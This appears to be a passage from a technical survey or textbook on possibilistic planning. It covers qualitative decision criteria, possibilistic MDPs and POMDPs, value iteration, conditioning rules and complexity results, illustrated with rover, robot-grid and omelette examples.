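Suppose the ledge is probably dry, and wet ground has possibility $\tfrac14$. The rover is due to arrive late either way, which is worth $\tfrac12$. Arriving on time if the ledge is dry would raise the value to $\tfrac34$. Arriving on time only if it is wet would leave the value at $\tfrac12$, because the rover would still be late in the more plausible case. An agent that averages over outcomes would prefer either change to the original plan. An observer can therefore use the condition to test the theory, since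 anyone who strictly prefers each change to the original plan is not following the pessimistic criterion. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin stress in *Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* that their approach is operationally testable.

The common scale for plausibility and preference also comes from the ranking of acts. Suppose one act gets the agent there on time if the ledge is dry but causes a fall otherwise, and another guarantees a late arrival. An agent that can rank every pair of acts can rank these two, and in doing so it compares its confidence that the ledge is dry with its liking for a late arrival. The derivation depends on the assumption that people can rank every pair of acts, which critics of the shared scale dispute. Its advantage is that it works with finitely many states, whereas Savage needed infinitely many to obtain numerical probabilities.

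Giving up the sure-thing principle causes a problem that does not arise in single choices. In Savage's theory, an agent that learns the weather is clear can compare routes by their outcomes in clear weather and ignore what would have happened in fog. Without the principle, its preference may still depend on the outcomes in fog. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin left the proper treatment of such conditional choices for later work, but a planner makes them at every step after the first.

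## Possibilistic planning over many steps

Suppose the rover first drives to a fork, which it may reach in clear weather or in fog, and only then chooses between the ledge and the road. If its preference in clear weather depended on what could have happened in fog, a planner would have to compare whole policies, and four actions and twenty states give about a trillion of them. *Towards qualitative approaches to multi-stage decision making* (Sabbadin, Fargier and Lang, 1998) proves that the pessimistic and optimistic criteria do not require this comparison when the agent can see its state, so the planner can work backwards from the last step, as in an ordinary MDP.

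### Plausible trajectories and good ones

A possibilistic MDP has the same states and actions as an ordinary one, but a level $\pi(s'|s,a)$ on the scale $L$ replaces each transition probability, and a preference level $\mu(s)$ replaces the reward. Under a policy $\delta$ the agent may follow various trajectories, which are sequences of states $\tau=(s_0,\dots,s_H)$. A trajectory is as possible as its least possible step:

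$$\pi(\tau)=\min_{t}\ \pi\big(s_{t+1}\,|\,s_t,\delta(s_t)\big).$$

A probabilistic planner would multiply the probabilities of the steps instead.

The preference level $\mu(\tau)$ of a trajectory depends on the task. If only the destination matters, it is the level of the last state. If every stage matters, it is the level of the worst state along the way. A rover that spends an hour stuck in sand (level $\tfrac14$) and still arrives on time (level 1) scores 1 by its last state and $\tfrac14$ by its worst. The value of a policy is then the pessimistic formula with trajectories in place of outcomes:

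$$U^-(\delta)=\min_\tau\ \max\big(n(\pi(\tau)),\ \mu(\tau)\big).$$

### Why backward induction still works

The Bellman equation for a fixed number of steps, and its pessimistic counterpart, are

$$V_t(s)=\max_{a\in A}\Big\{R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big\},$$

$$u_t(s)=\max_{a\in A}\ \min\Big\{\mu(s),\ \min_{s'}\max\big(n(\pi(s'|s,a)),\,u_{t+1}(s')\big)\Big\}.$$

The possibilistic planner takes a minimum over next states instead of the probabilistic planner's weighted sum, and an implausible next state can lower that minimum only a little. It also brings in the current state's own level, $\mu(s)$, by a minimum instead of an addition. If only the destination matters, $\mu(s)$ serves only as the value of each state at the final step. The optimistic version replaces the minimum over next states with $\max_{s'}\min(\pi(s'|s,a),u_{t+1}(s'))$.

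At the fork, only the destination matters. Clear weather is entirely plausible and fog has possibility $\tfrac14$. In clear weather a fall from the ledge has possibility $\tfrac14$, so the ledge is worth $\tfrac34$ and the road $\tfrac12$. In fog a fall is as plausible as a safe crossing, so the ledge is worth 0 and the road still $\tfrac12$. The planner therefore picks the ledge for clear weather and the road for fog, and the value at the start is

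$$\min\big\{\max(n(1),\tfrac34),\ \max(n(\tfrac14),\tfrac12)\big\}=\min\{\tfrac34,\tfrac34\}=\tfrac34.$$

Two facts make this legitimate. Because $n$ turns a minimum into a maximum, the value of a two-step plan splits by stages:

$$\min_{s_1,s_2}\max\big(n(\pi_1),n(\pi_2),\mu(s_2)\big)=\min_{s_1}\max\Big(n(\pi_1),\ \min_{s_2}\max\big(n(\pi_2),\mu(s_2)\big)\Big),$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the possibilities of the two steps. The inner minimum is just the value of $s_1$, so the planner can compute it beforehand. The other fact, familiar from mixtures of lotteries, is that a better continuation at $s_1$ never makes the whole plan worse. Fargier, Ben Amor and Guezguez (2012), in *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, call this property weak monotonicity.

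However, a better continuation may leave the value of the plan unchanged, so a policy can be optimal at the start and still choose badly later. A policy that takes the ledge in fog as well has a value of $\min\{\tfrac34,\max(\tfrac34,0)\}=\tfrac34$ at the start, the same as the sensible policy, although a fall from the ledge in fog is entirely plausible. With expected reward, a bad action in any state that the rover may reach always lowers the value of the plan. Backward induction never returns the reckless policy, because it chooses the best action in fog separately. Sabbadin and colleagues give a similar example and note that their method misses some optimal policies. That is no loss, since the policies it does find remain optimal from every later state. A rover that follows one of them has no reason to change its plan at the fork, whereas one that optimises the CVaR of the total may.

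The amount of computation grows with the number of steps, the number of actions and the square of the number of states, as in ordinary dynamic programming. Taking a minimum over outcomes, unlike summing over them, also lets the planner reject an action early. If the best action so far is worth $\tfrac12$ and one outcome of the next action scores $\tfrac14$, the planner can drop that action without checking its other outcomes, since they can't raise the minimum.

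### What takes the place of discounting

Many tasks have no fixed number of steps. In an ordinary MDP, discounting makes value iteration converge by shrinking the differences between successive estimates, but the minimum and maximum operations used in possibilistic planning do not shrink them. For example, a machine might switch between a good state (level 1) and a bad one (level 0) at every step, whatever the agent does. If only the last state matters, the good state is worth 1 when an even number of steps remains and 0 when an odd number remains, so the values alternate forever.

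To rule this out, Sabbadin treats the preference function as a ranking of the states that the agent should reach and stay in, and assumes that an action "stay" keeps the agent where it is with certainty. Another round of planning then never lowers a value, because the agent can use the extra step to stay. The scale has finitely many levels, so the values must eventually stop rising. Drougard and colleagues bound the number of rounds by the number of states times the number of levels, since every round that changes anything raises the value of at least one state by at least one level. The resulting values are exact, whereas those of a discounted planner only approach the exact values.

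Possibilistic value iteration starts from $u(s)=\mu(s)$ and repeats

$$u(s)\leftarrow\max_{a\in A}\ \min_{s'}\ \max\big(n(\pi(s'|s,a)),\,u(s')\big).$$

Unlike in a discounted problem, the starting values affect the result. When "stay" is available, any assignment of the same level to every state solves the possibilistic equation, so a planner that started with level 1 everywhere would stop at once and rate every state as perfect.

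Sabbadin's example is a robot in a room divided into a three-by-three grid of squares. The bottom right square is the goal and has preference level 1, the two squares next to it have 0.5, and the rest have 0. The robot can stay or move in four directions. Reaching the square it aims for has possibility 1, but it may slip, with a lower possibility, into a neighbouring one. From a square next to the goal, a slip to a square with preference 0 has possibility 0.2, so moving towards the goal has value 0.8, and the square's value rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the first round. The middle square rises from 0 to 0.5 in that round, because the robot can aim for a neighbour of the goal, and to 0.8 in the next. The value 0.8 spreads through the room, and after four rounds neither the values nor the actions change. With seven levels and at most nine squares, the calculation could have taken up to 63 rounds.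 Sabbadin observes that the number of rounds is roughly the number of steps on the longest route to the goal.

A "stay" action is a reasonable assumption for a robot on a floor but a poor one for a glider. It makes the values converge, as a discount factor does. But it doesn't give the agent a discount factor's reason to hurry, because a goal reached after 300 steps is worth as much as one reached after three.

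### The policy that waits for ever

This indifference to delay caused an error in the early algorithms. Drougard and colleagues show this with a two-state example. The agent starts in a worthless state and can either stay there or move, with certainty, to a state with level 1. After one round of the algorithm, the starting state has value 1 because the agent can move. In the next round, moving and staying both lead to a state with value 1, so the actions tie. An algorithm that reads its policy off the final values may then choose to stay, leaving the agent in the worthless state forever. Discounting prevents such a tie because waiting one step reduces the value by a fraction. Ordinary MDPs without discounting can have the same problem.

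In their repair, the policy starts with "stay" everywhere, and the planner changes the action in a state only in a round in which the value of that state strictly rises. In the example, moving raises the value from 0 to 1 in the first round, and the tie in the second round changes nothing. "Stay" remains only in states whose value never rises. The rule also favours speed, since it keeps the action that first achieved the best value. Sabbadin had written that value iteration finds, among the best policies, those with the shortest path to a goal. The two-state example contradicts this for the original algorithm, but the claim holds once the strict-rise rule is added.

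Drougard and colleagues prove that the repaired algorithm returns an optimal policy under the optimistic criterion, which requires only one good trajectory. They recommend this criterion for tasks in which the agent cannot get trapped in a bad state. It is hard to defend for other tasks, because at every step it relies on the best of the entirely plausible outcomes. The pessimistic criterion is the natural choice for tasks in which the agent can get trapped, such as the rover on the ledge. Drougard and colleagues wrote in 2013 that optimality seemed hard to prove under the pessimistic criterion, since a policy has to do well on every plausible trajectory.

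A short argument covers the pessimistic case, provided the planner updates all states together in each round. Suppose the algorithm has given a state the value $\tfrac34$ and the agent follows the returned policy from there. Steps with possibility $\tfrac14$ or less can be ignored, because they cannot lower a value below $\tfrac34$. Each remaining step leads either to a state with a higher final value or to a state with the same value that reached it in an earlier round. The agent therefore never returns to a state it has left, and within as many steps as there are states it reaches one where the policy is to stay. The value of that state is its own preference level, which is at least $\tfrac34$. The same reasoning works for any other level.

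The difficulty with ties arises only when the destination alone matters. *Lexicographic refinements in stationary possibilistic Markov Decision Processes* (Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, 2018) uses the equation in which every state's level counts. Starting from $\mu$, the values can then only fall, so they settle even without "stay". Any action that attains the maximum will do, because the value now depends on every state along the way and an agent can't achieve it just by planning to leave later. But this version suits tasks that involve avoiding bad states rather than reaching a goal. In Sabbadin's room, a square with level 0 would keep the value 0 however close it was to the goal, so the robot would have no reason to move.

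### Small gains and losses do not add up

Under expected reward, ten small losses reduce the total ten times as much as one. A possibilistic planner cannot represent this, because the minimum of ten equal levels is the same level. If a delay lowers a state's preference level to $\tfrac34$, a trajectory with fifty delays is as good as one with a single delay. Sabbadin and colleagues suggest that actions could have preference levels too, with small-penalty actions near the top of the scale, but fifty such actions would again count the same as one.

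The same is true of dangers. Suppose the rover has to cross twenty ledges in a row, each with a possibility of $\tfrac14$ that it falls. Possibilities do not accumulate, so the whole route is worth $\tfrac34$ and still beats the road, as a single ledge did. If the probability of a fall is 5% on each ledge, the chance of at least one fall is 64%, and the expected reward of the route is about −92, compared with 73 for the road.

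The defence is that the twenty ledges may not pose separate risks. If the engineer's doubt concerns one fact, such as whether this type of rock can bear the rover's weight, then either all the ledges hold or none does, and the danger does not grow with their number. This defence works well when the uncertainty comes from ignorance, but it fails for chance events such as wheel slips, because their risk accumulates.

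A possibilistic planner also cannot count on trying again. In Sabbadin's room, the value of the squares next to the goal never rises above 0.8, however many steps the robot has, because slipping a thousand times in a row has the same possibility as slipping once. The problem is worse with the jammed door, where a push fails one time in five. An engineer may well call failure entirely plausible and give it possibility 1, the same as success. The pessimistic value of pushing then equals the value of waiting, so the robot never has a reason to push, even though five pushes would open the door with a probability of 99.97%. The optimistic criterion gives pushing the value 1, which explains why it works well for tasks that allow a second attempt.

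A designer can restore some of the accumulation by recording the number of delays so far in the state, as with the running total for a concave utility, and having the preference function rank the counts. This makes the problem larger, and a five-level scale can separate the counts into at most five groups. Repeated surprises still do not accumulate, because the planner computes their possibility with a minimum. Lexicographic value iteration removes some of the ties by comparing more than the single worst level.

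### Which criteria keep planning easy

Besides MDPs, planners use decision trees, which represent every choice and every possible outcome as a branch. The number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree, but a planner that works backwards from the leaves crosses each branch only once. Fargier and colleagues examined which criteria allow this method to find an optimal strategy.

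| Criterion | What it compares | Finding an optimal strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, optimistic | One level per option | Polynomial time |
| Giang and Shenoy's pairs | A pair of levels per option | Polynomial time |
| Likely dominance | Which of two options is more likely to turn out better | Polynomial time |
| Order-of-magnitude expected utility | Sums of ranks | Polynomial time |
| Possibilistic Choquet integrals | Numerical utilities weighted by necessity or possibility | NP-hard |

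Polynomial time here means polynomial in the size of the tree. The tree can be far larger than an MDP for the same task because it repeats a state for every history that leads to it. NP-hard means no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Likely dominance is meant for people who refuse to put plausibility and preference on one scale. Its ties are not transitive, since A can tie with B and B with C while A beats C. Strict preference is still transitive, so working backwards finds a best strategy, though not necessarily all of them.

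The Choquet integral keeps possibility or necessity as the measure of uncertainty but gives outcomes numerical utilities whose differences matter. With necessity, and with utilities $u_1<\dots<u_k$ above zero, the value of an option is

$$\sum_{i}(u_i-u_{i-1})\,N(\text{utility at least }u_i),\qquad u_0=0.$$

Weak monotonicity fails here, as a numerical example by Fargier and colleagues demonstrates. Option A yields utility 0 with possibility 0.2, 0.51 with possibility 0.5, and 1 with possibility 1. Option B yields 0 with possibility 0.1, 0.5 with possibility 0.6, and 1 with possibility 1. Their values are

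$$A:\ 0.51\times0.8+0.49\times0.5=0.653,\qquad B:\ 0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.4=0.650,$$

so A is better. Now suppose the agent reaches this choice only with possibility 0.55, and otherwise, with possibility 1, faces a lottery that is almost certain to yield 1. No outcome of the choice can now have a possibility above 0.55. For A this changes nothing, but the middle outcome of B falls from 0.6 to 0.55, which raises the necessity of getting 1 from 0.4 to 0.45. The plan with B is worth 0.675 and the plan with A still 0.653. A planner that works backwards chooses A at the later node and misses the better plan. Computing the value of a given strategy remains easy, but finding the best one is NP-hard, whether the weights are necessities or possibilities.

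Order-of-magnitude expected utility allows some accumulation without this penalty. It uses ranks of disbelief, which Wolfgang Spohn introduced. An event of rank 0 is unsurprising, and rank $i$ stands for a probability of the order of $\varepsilon^i$, where $\varepsilon$ is very small. Ranks add up along a trajectory, so two surprises of rank 1 make one of rank 2. If each failure at the jammed door has rank 1, a run of failures becomes less believable as it gets longer. Utilities also have ranks, from 0 for the best outcomes to infinity for the worst. The value of an option is the smallest sum of the two ranks over its outcomes, and a lower value is better.

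This criterion is of little use for avoiding disasters. On the ledge, arriving on time has rank 0 for both surprise and utility, so the ledge gets the best possible value, 0, no matter how plausible a fall is.

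## Possibilistic planning when the state is hidden

In 1999, Sabbadin extended possibilistic planning to agents that cannot see their state. A possibilistic POMDP is a possibilistic MDP with a finite set of observations and levels $\pi(o|s',a)$ on the scale $L$. Each level measures how plausible it is that the agent observes $o$ after action $a$ brings it to state $s'$. The agent's belief state $\beta$ is a possibility distribution over the states.

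A finite scale allows only finitely many beliefs, so a planner can in principle enumerate them as it would the states of an MDP. To do so, it needs a belief update that uses only comparisons between levels.

### From one belief to the next

Before it takes an action $a$, the agent can predict how plausible each state will be afterwards:

$$\beta_a(s')=\max_{s}\ \min\big(\pi(s'|s,a),\,\beta(s)\big).$$

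A state is as plausible as the most plausible way of getting there, and a way of getting there is as plausible as the weaker of its two parts, the starting state and the move. The agent can then work out how plausible each observation is:

$$\beta_a(o)=\max_{s'}\ \min\big(\pi(o|s',a),\,\beta_a(s')\big).$$

Once it has observed $o$, it conditions its belief on the observation:

$$\beta_a^o(s')=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \min\big(\pi(o|s',a),\beta_a(s')\big)=\beta_a(o)>0,\\[2pt] \min\big(\pi(o|s',a),\beta_a(s')\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

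In words, each state receives the lower of its predicted level and the level of the observation in that state. The agent then raises the highest resulting level to 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

Drougard and colleagues gave the rule in this form in 2013. Sabbadin's general definition of conditioning leads to the same rule, but the formula for beliefs printed in the 1999 article is slightly different and can lose information. For example, if two states both have level 1 and an observation has level 1 in one and $\tfrac12$ in the other, the printed formula leaves both states at 1.

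We can apply these rules to Kaelbling and colleagues' row of four squares, with the goal on the third. In the probabilistic version, a move goes in the wrong direction with probability 0.1. Suppose an engineer finds this quite surprising and gives it level $\tfrac14$. The agent starts on square 1, 2 or 4, each with level 1, and moves east. The predicted levels for the four squares are $\tfrac14$, 1, 1 and 1. Square 1 gets $\tfrac14$ because the agent can be there only if the move went wrong. The agent does not see the goal, which rules out square 3, so its belief is $(\tfrac14,1,0,1)$. After another move east without seeing the goal, the belief is $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,0,1)$.

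At the same point Bayes' rule gave square 4 a probability of 0.736, so both agents believe they are in square 4. If they move east a third time and again do not see the goal, the Bayesian's probability for square 4 rises to 0.85, while the possibilistic belief does not change.

### Several rules for conditioning

In probability theory, conditioning follows from the equation $P(A\cap B)=P(B|A)\,P(A)$, which has exactly one solution for $P(B|A)$ if $A$ has a positive probability. The ordinal counterpart replaces the product with a minimum:

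$$\Pi(A\cap B)=\min\big(\Pi(B|A),\,\Pi(A)\big).$$

This equation can have several solutions. For example, the robot assigns level 1 to an exit in the north wall, $\tfrac34$ to one in the east wall and $\tfrac14$ to a staircase in the floor. It inspects the north wall and finds no exit, an event with possibility $\tfrac34$. The new level $x$ of the staircase must satisfy $\min(x,\tfrac34)=\tfrac14$, so it stays at $\tfrac14$. The new level of the east wall must satisfy $\min(x,\tfrac34)=\tfrac34$, which holds for both $\tfrac34$ and 1.

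The usual choice is the largest solution, here 1. *An Ordinal View of Independence with Application to Plausible Reasoning* (2013) justifies it by the principle of minimal specificity, which is to choose the least committed distribution, the one that gives every event the highest level it can have. In the example the robot has no choice, because some location must have level 1. If the west wall had also been at $\tfrac34$, the equation would have allowed the robot to raise one wall to 1 and not the other, but under the principle it would raise both.

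Other operations can take the place of the minimum. Vejnarová (2013), in *Conditional Independence and Markov Properties in Possibility Theory*, treats conditioning as a whole family of rules, one for each such operation. The product, for instance, leads to Dempster's rule, which divides all the remaining levels by the highest of them. Hsia (2013), in *Possibilistic Conditioning and Propagation*, compares it with the minimum rule and with one by Yager that adds the same amount to every remaining level. For the robot they give different results:

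| | East wall | Staircase |
|---|---|---|
| Before the inspection | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Minimum rule | 1 | 1/4 |
| Dempster's rule (division) | 1 | 1/3 |
| Yager's rule (addition) | 1 | 1/2 |

Sabbadin notes that possibility theory has no universally accepted notion of conditioning and chooses the minimum rule because the model is purely ordinal. Division produces $\tfrac13$, which is not on the five-level scale, and addition requires the distances between levels to be meaningful. *Possibilistic logic bases and possibilistic graphs* (2013) states more generally that the product is not compatible with a finite scale, and *Graphical readings of possibilistic logic bases* (2013) assigns the minimum rule to ordinal scales and the product rule to numerical ones.

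The minimum rule has a drawback, which Hsia identified with a simple test. If two facts are independent, learning one should not change the agent's opinion of the other. Suppose a cracked ledge has possibility $\tfrac12$, a flat battery has possibility $\tfrac14$, and the two are independent. When the rover learns that its battery is flat, the possibility of a crack should stay at $\tfrac12$. Under the minimum rule, it instead becomes either 1 or the possibility of a crack together with a flat battery, which is at most $\tfrac14$.

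If the rover gives the combination the lower of the two levels, as is usual, a crack and no crack both end up at level 1, so an unrelated surprise about the battery has erased what the rover believed about the ledge. Dempster's rule passes the test because the combination then has level $\tfrac18$, and $\tfrac18$ divided by $\tfrac14$ is $\tfrac12$. Hsia found that it was the only one of the three rules to pass, though a rule outside those three might also pass.

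A planner could avoid the problem by using Dempster's rule and numerical levels, but repeated multiplication and division would keep creating new levels, so the set of beliefs might become infinite.

### Conflicting observations

The minimum rule also determines how an agent handles conflicting evidence. Suppose the rover doesn't know whether the ledge is solid or cracked. Its belief is a pair of possibility levels, the first for solid and the second for cracked. The ledge does not change while the rover takes photographs, so the prediction step doesn't change the belief. The rover starts in total ignorance, at $(1,1)$.

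| Photograph | Levels of the observation | Lower of belief and observation | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly clear, looks solid | (1, 1/2) | (1, 1/2) | (1, 1/2) |
| Blurred, shows a crack | (3/4, 1) | (3/4, 1/2) | (1, 1/2) |
| Close-up, shows a crack | (1/4, 1) | (1/4, 1/2) | (1/4, 1) |

The blurred photograph contradicts the rover's belief but does not change it, because a solid ledge could easily look cracked in such a picture. The close-up reverses the belief at once because it is more reliable than the photograph on which the belief was based. Drougard and colleagues explain that a more reliable observation strengthens the belief if it agrees and reverses it if it disagrees, while a less reliable observation has no effect.

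Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, weak evidence can accumulate. Suppose the rover starts with even odds, and its first photograph has probability 0.8 if the ledge is solid and 0.2 if it is cracked. The probability that the ledge is solid is then 0.8. Each later photograph is blurred and shows a crack, which has probability 0.4 if the ledge is solid and 0.6 if it is cracked, so it multiplies the odds of a solid ledge by two thirds. The probability of a solid ledge falls to 0.54 after three such photographs and 0.44 after four. The four weak readings together outweigh the first, which no number of them could do under the possibilistic rule.

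Ignoring the weak readings is sensible if they share a source of error. A low sun may cast a shadow that looks like a crack in every photograph taken from the same spot, and then four photographs give the rover little more information than one. A Bayesian can allow for this by including the light in the model. If the four photographs count as a single reading, the probability of a solid ledge is 0.73, so the rover still believes the ledge is solid. But somebody has to suspect that the errors are shared. If the planner wrongly assumes they are independent, each new photograph with the same shadow will make it more confident that there is a crack.

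If the errors really are independent, the possibilistic rule wastes information. After twenty weak readings that all show a crack, the Bayesian would put the probability of a solid ledge at about 0.1%, while the possibilistic rover would still treat a solid ledge as entirely plausible and a crack as somewhat surprising. A designer could fix this by treating a batch of twenty photographs as one observation with more decisive possibility levels, but would then have to judge how strong the combined evidence is, which is usually done with probability theory.

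More strangely, equally reliable observations can make the final belief depend on the order of the photographs, which never happens under Bayes' rule if the state stays the same. If a photograph with levels $(\tfrac12,1)$ follows the one with levels $(1,\tfrac12)$, they cancel and the belief returns to $(1,1)$, as if the rover had seen nothing. A blurred photograph with levels $(\tfrac34,1)$ would then move the belief to $(\tfrac34,1)$. If the blurred photograph had come before the other two cancelled, it would not have affected the final belief, which would have been $(1,1)$.

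### Choosing actions

A planner can treat a possibilistic POMDP as a possibilistic MDP whose states are beliefs. The pessimistic Bellman equation becomes

$$u_t(\beta)=\max_{a\in A}\ \min\Big\{\mu(\beta),\ \min_{o}\max\big(n(\beta_a(o)),\,u_{t+1}(\beta_a^o)\big)\Big\},$$

$$\mu(\beta)=\min_{s}\max\big(n(\beta(s)),\,\mu(s)\big).$$

The preference level $\mu(\beta)$ of a belief $\beta$ is its pessimistic value. Observations replace next states in the equation. Sabbadin compares the problem to a game in which nature picks the worst possible observation after each of the agent's actions. If only the final state matters, $\mu(\beta)$ enters only at the last step.

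Drougard and colleagues use a mixed criterion. They judge observations optimistically, by the best plausible one, but keep the pessimistic value for beliefs so that the planner prefers informative beliefs. If beliefs were also valued optimistically, a robot that might be anywhere, including the goal, would rate its position as highly as a robot that knew it had arrived. For their algorithm to converge, the action "stay" must leave both the state and the belief unchanged, so they assume that the agent observes nothing new when it stays.

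The pessimistic criterion can make it worthwhile to check a hidden state before acting. Garcia and Sabbadin (2008), in *Complexity results and algorithms for possibilistic influence diagrams*, analyse a version of Savage's omelette problem. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. On a scale from 0 to 5, a fresh egg has possibility 5 and a rotten one 3. A six-egg omelette has preference level 5, a five-egg omelette 3 and no omelette 0. Breaking the sixth egg into a cup to check it means washing the cup, which limits the level to 4. Wasting a fresh egg limits it to 2.

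Breaking the egg straight into the bowl has a pessimistic value of $\max(5-3,0)=2$, because a rotten egg would ruin the omelette. Throwing the egg away unseen is also worth 2. Breaking it into a cup first and using it only if it is fresh gives level 4 with a fresh egg and 3 with a rotten one, so this plan is worth 3 and the cautious cook chooses it. An optimistic cook breaks the egg straight into the bowl, which is worth 5, because using the cup can only add to the washing-up.

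Garcia and Sabbadin show that, under the optimistic criterion, some fixed sequence of actions always achieves the best value without depending on what the agent observes. But if events differ from the ones the agent hoped for, the rest of the sequence may no longer be a good plan, and the agent has to plan again.

Even under the pessimistic criterion, looking before acting sometimes adds no value. Suppose the rover knows nothing about the ledge and can take the close-up before choosing a route. Crossing without looking is worth 0 and the road is worth $\tfrac12$. If the close-up shows a solid ledge, crossing is worth $\tfrac34$; if it shows a crack, the road is still worth $\tfrac12$. Both observations are entirely plausible, so looking first is worth the lower of the two values, $\tfrac12$, the same as taking the road at once. With even odds, an always accurate close-up and the usual rewards,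 the expected value of looking first is 86.5, compared with 73 for the road.

If there were two ledges and exactly one would hold, crossing either without looking would be worth 0 and looking first would be worth $\tfrac34$. Under the pessimistic criterion, information therefore has value when the agent needs it to avoid a bad outcome, but not when it would only give the agent a chance of a better one.

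### A robot that sees only the walls

Sabbadin illustrates a complete plan with a robot in a room of nine squares, where the goal is at the bottom right and obstacles fill the top middle and bottom left squares. The robot does not know where it is, but it always sees correctly which sides of its square are closed.

The top corners look the same, with walls on three sides, and so do the middle left and bottom middle squares, with walls on the left and below. The other three squares have unique patterns. Starting from total ignorance, the robot can reach eight beliefs, counting the initial one. Five correspond to the five wall patterns, and the last two arise when the robot can work out from its past whether it is on the middle left or the bottom middle square. For example, if it moves down from the centre and sees walls on the left and below, it must be on the bottom middle square, because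 a move down from the centre cannot lead to the middle left one.

The planner applies value iteration to these eight beliefs:

| Belief | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Stay |
| Middle right | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Down |
| Bottom middle | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Right |
| Centre | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Down |
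| Middle left | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Right |
| Middle left or bottom middle | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Right |
| Either top corner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Down |
| Anywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Down |

The robot begins by moving down. If it then sees walls on the left and below, it does not need to know which of the two squares it is on, because moving right is the best action on both. After that move, the robot is either at the goal or in the centre, and the next observation shows which.

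A robot that knows its position but is not yet at the goal can also guarantee only 0.8, so being lost does not lower the value here. This is partly because the room is small and the observations are reliable, and partly because the criterion ignores the length of the route.

### How many beliefs there are

The number of possible beliefs is easy to calculate. If the planner gives each of $|S|$ states one of $|L|$ levels, there are $|L|^{|S|}$ ways to do it. Some of them are not possibility distributions, because no state has level 1. These use only the other $|L|-1$ levels, so there are $(|L|-1)^{|S|}$ of them. The number of beliefs is therefore

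$$|L|^{|S|}-(|L|-1)^{|S|}.$$

With five levels and two states, this gives $25-16=9$ beliefs. With ten states there are 8,717,049, and with twenty about 94 trillion. The lost robot was a favorable case, since it could reach only eight of the 61,741 beliefs that seven squares allow on a five-level scale.

Comparing the finite set of possibilistic beliefs with the infinite set of probabilistic ones slightly overstates the possibilistic model's advantage, because a probabilistic planner does not have to treat each belief separately. Nearby beliefs have similar values, and many solution methods exploit this. Distinguishing between beliefs can also be useful, as the twenty photographs showed. A finite set still has the advantage that a planner can compute an exact solution and detect when it has finished. In their 2015 paper, Drougard and colleagues combine possibilistic beliefs with probabilistic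 dynamics to keep this advantage.

### Complexity of the two models

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a probabilistic POMDP is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is fixed and no larger than the number of states. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, and every known method for solving them takes exponential time in the worst case.

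The problem is harder still when the number of steps is not fixed. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) reports that probabilistic planning is then undecidable even if the agent observes nothing, meaning that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a good enough plan exists. There are infinitely many probability distributions over a finite set of states, so a planner may have to search infinitely many plans to find the answer.

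The survey extends this claim of undecidability to optimal and near-optimal solutions under expected discounted reward. For near-optimal solutions the claim seems too strong, because discounting makes rewards in the distant future negligible. If no reward exceeds 100 in size and the discount factor is 0.95, everything after step 200 adds up to at most about 0.07. A planner can solve the 200-step problem and get within any fixed margin of the optimum by looking further ahead, although this may take an enormous amount of computation. Undecidability still limits exact solutions.

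*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) studies whether a policy with finite memory can achieve a goal about endless behaviour with probability 1. This question is decidable but EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case. The answer depends only on which transitions and observations have a positive probability, not on the exact values, so the planner in effect uses a two-level scale of possible and impossible.

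Possibilistic planning is similar on a finite scale with more levels. Sabbadin's algorithm always finishes, with a running-time bound proportional to $|L|^{2|S|+1}|A|^2|O|$, where $|O|$ is the number of observations. With five levels, each additional state multiplies the bound by 25. If the agent can see its state, Sabbadin's corresponding bound grows only with the square of the number of states.

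Garcia and Sabbadin locate the difficulty more precisely for problems with a fixed sequence of decisions. They use influence diagrams, which describe a problem by its variables and the links between them instead of listing all its states.

| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic POMDP, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Probabilistic POMDP, unlimited steps, exact answer | Undecidable |
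| Probabilistic POMDP, success with probability 1, finite memory | EXPTIME-complete |
| Possibilistic POMDP, unlimited steps | Solvable in exponential time |
| Possibilistic influence diagram, optimistic | NP-complete |
| Possibilistic influence diagram, pessimistic | PSPACE-complete |
| Possibilistic influence diagram, pessimistic, no observations | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

The optimistic problem is the easiest because one good course of events is enough, and a computer can check a proposed one quickly. Under the pessimistic criterion, the agent's decisions alternate with nature's moves, and the plan has to deal with every plausible reply. If the agent observes nothing before it has made all its decisions, it commits to a whole plan and nature replies once, which puts the problem in $\Sigma_2^p$, a class between NP and PSPACE.

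Two problems with the same label in the table may not take equally long to solve, because an influence diagram can be exponentially smaller than a list of the states it describes. The models differ most clearly on tasks with no fixed end, where a possibilistic planner can always find an exact solution but may have to go through an exponential number of beliefs.

### When only part of the state is hidden

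In many tasks, the agent can see most of what matters. Drougard and colleagues consider a robot that always knows its position on a three-by-three grid but doesn't know which of two targets is the right one. Nine positions and two possible targets give 18 states. With five levels, the general formula gives $5^{18}-4^{18}$ beliefs, more than 3.7 trillion. Their ordinary possibilistic POMDP planner could not solve even this small problem.

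Almost none of these beliefs can occur. The robot sees its position, so conditioning gives level 0 to every state with a different position, and the robot only has to remember its position and a belief about the targets. Two hidden states and five levels allow 9 beliefs about the targets, so with 9 positions there are $9\times9=81$ combinations. Drougard and colleagues prove that the planner can apply the Bellman equation to these 81 combinations alone without losing optimality. They call the model a mixed-observable MDP, after a probabilistic model with the same structure.

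In the probabilistic version, a belief over all 18 states is specified by 17 independent numbers. If the robot sees its position, it needs only one number, the probability that the first target is the right one. This also makes the problem much easier, but there are still infinitely many beliefs.

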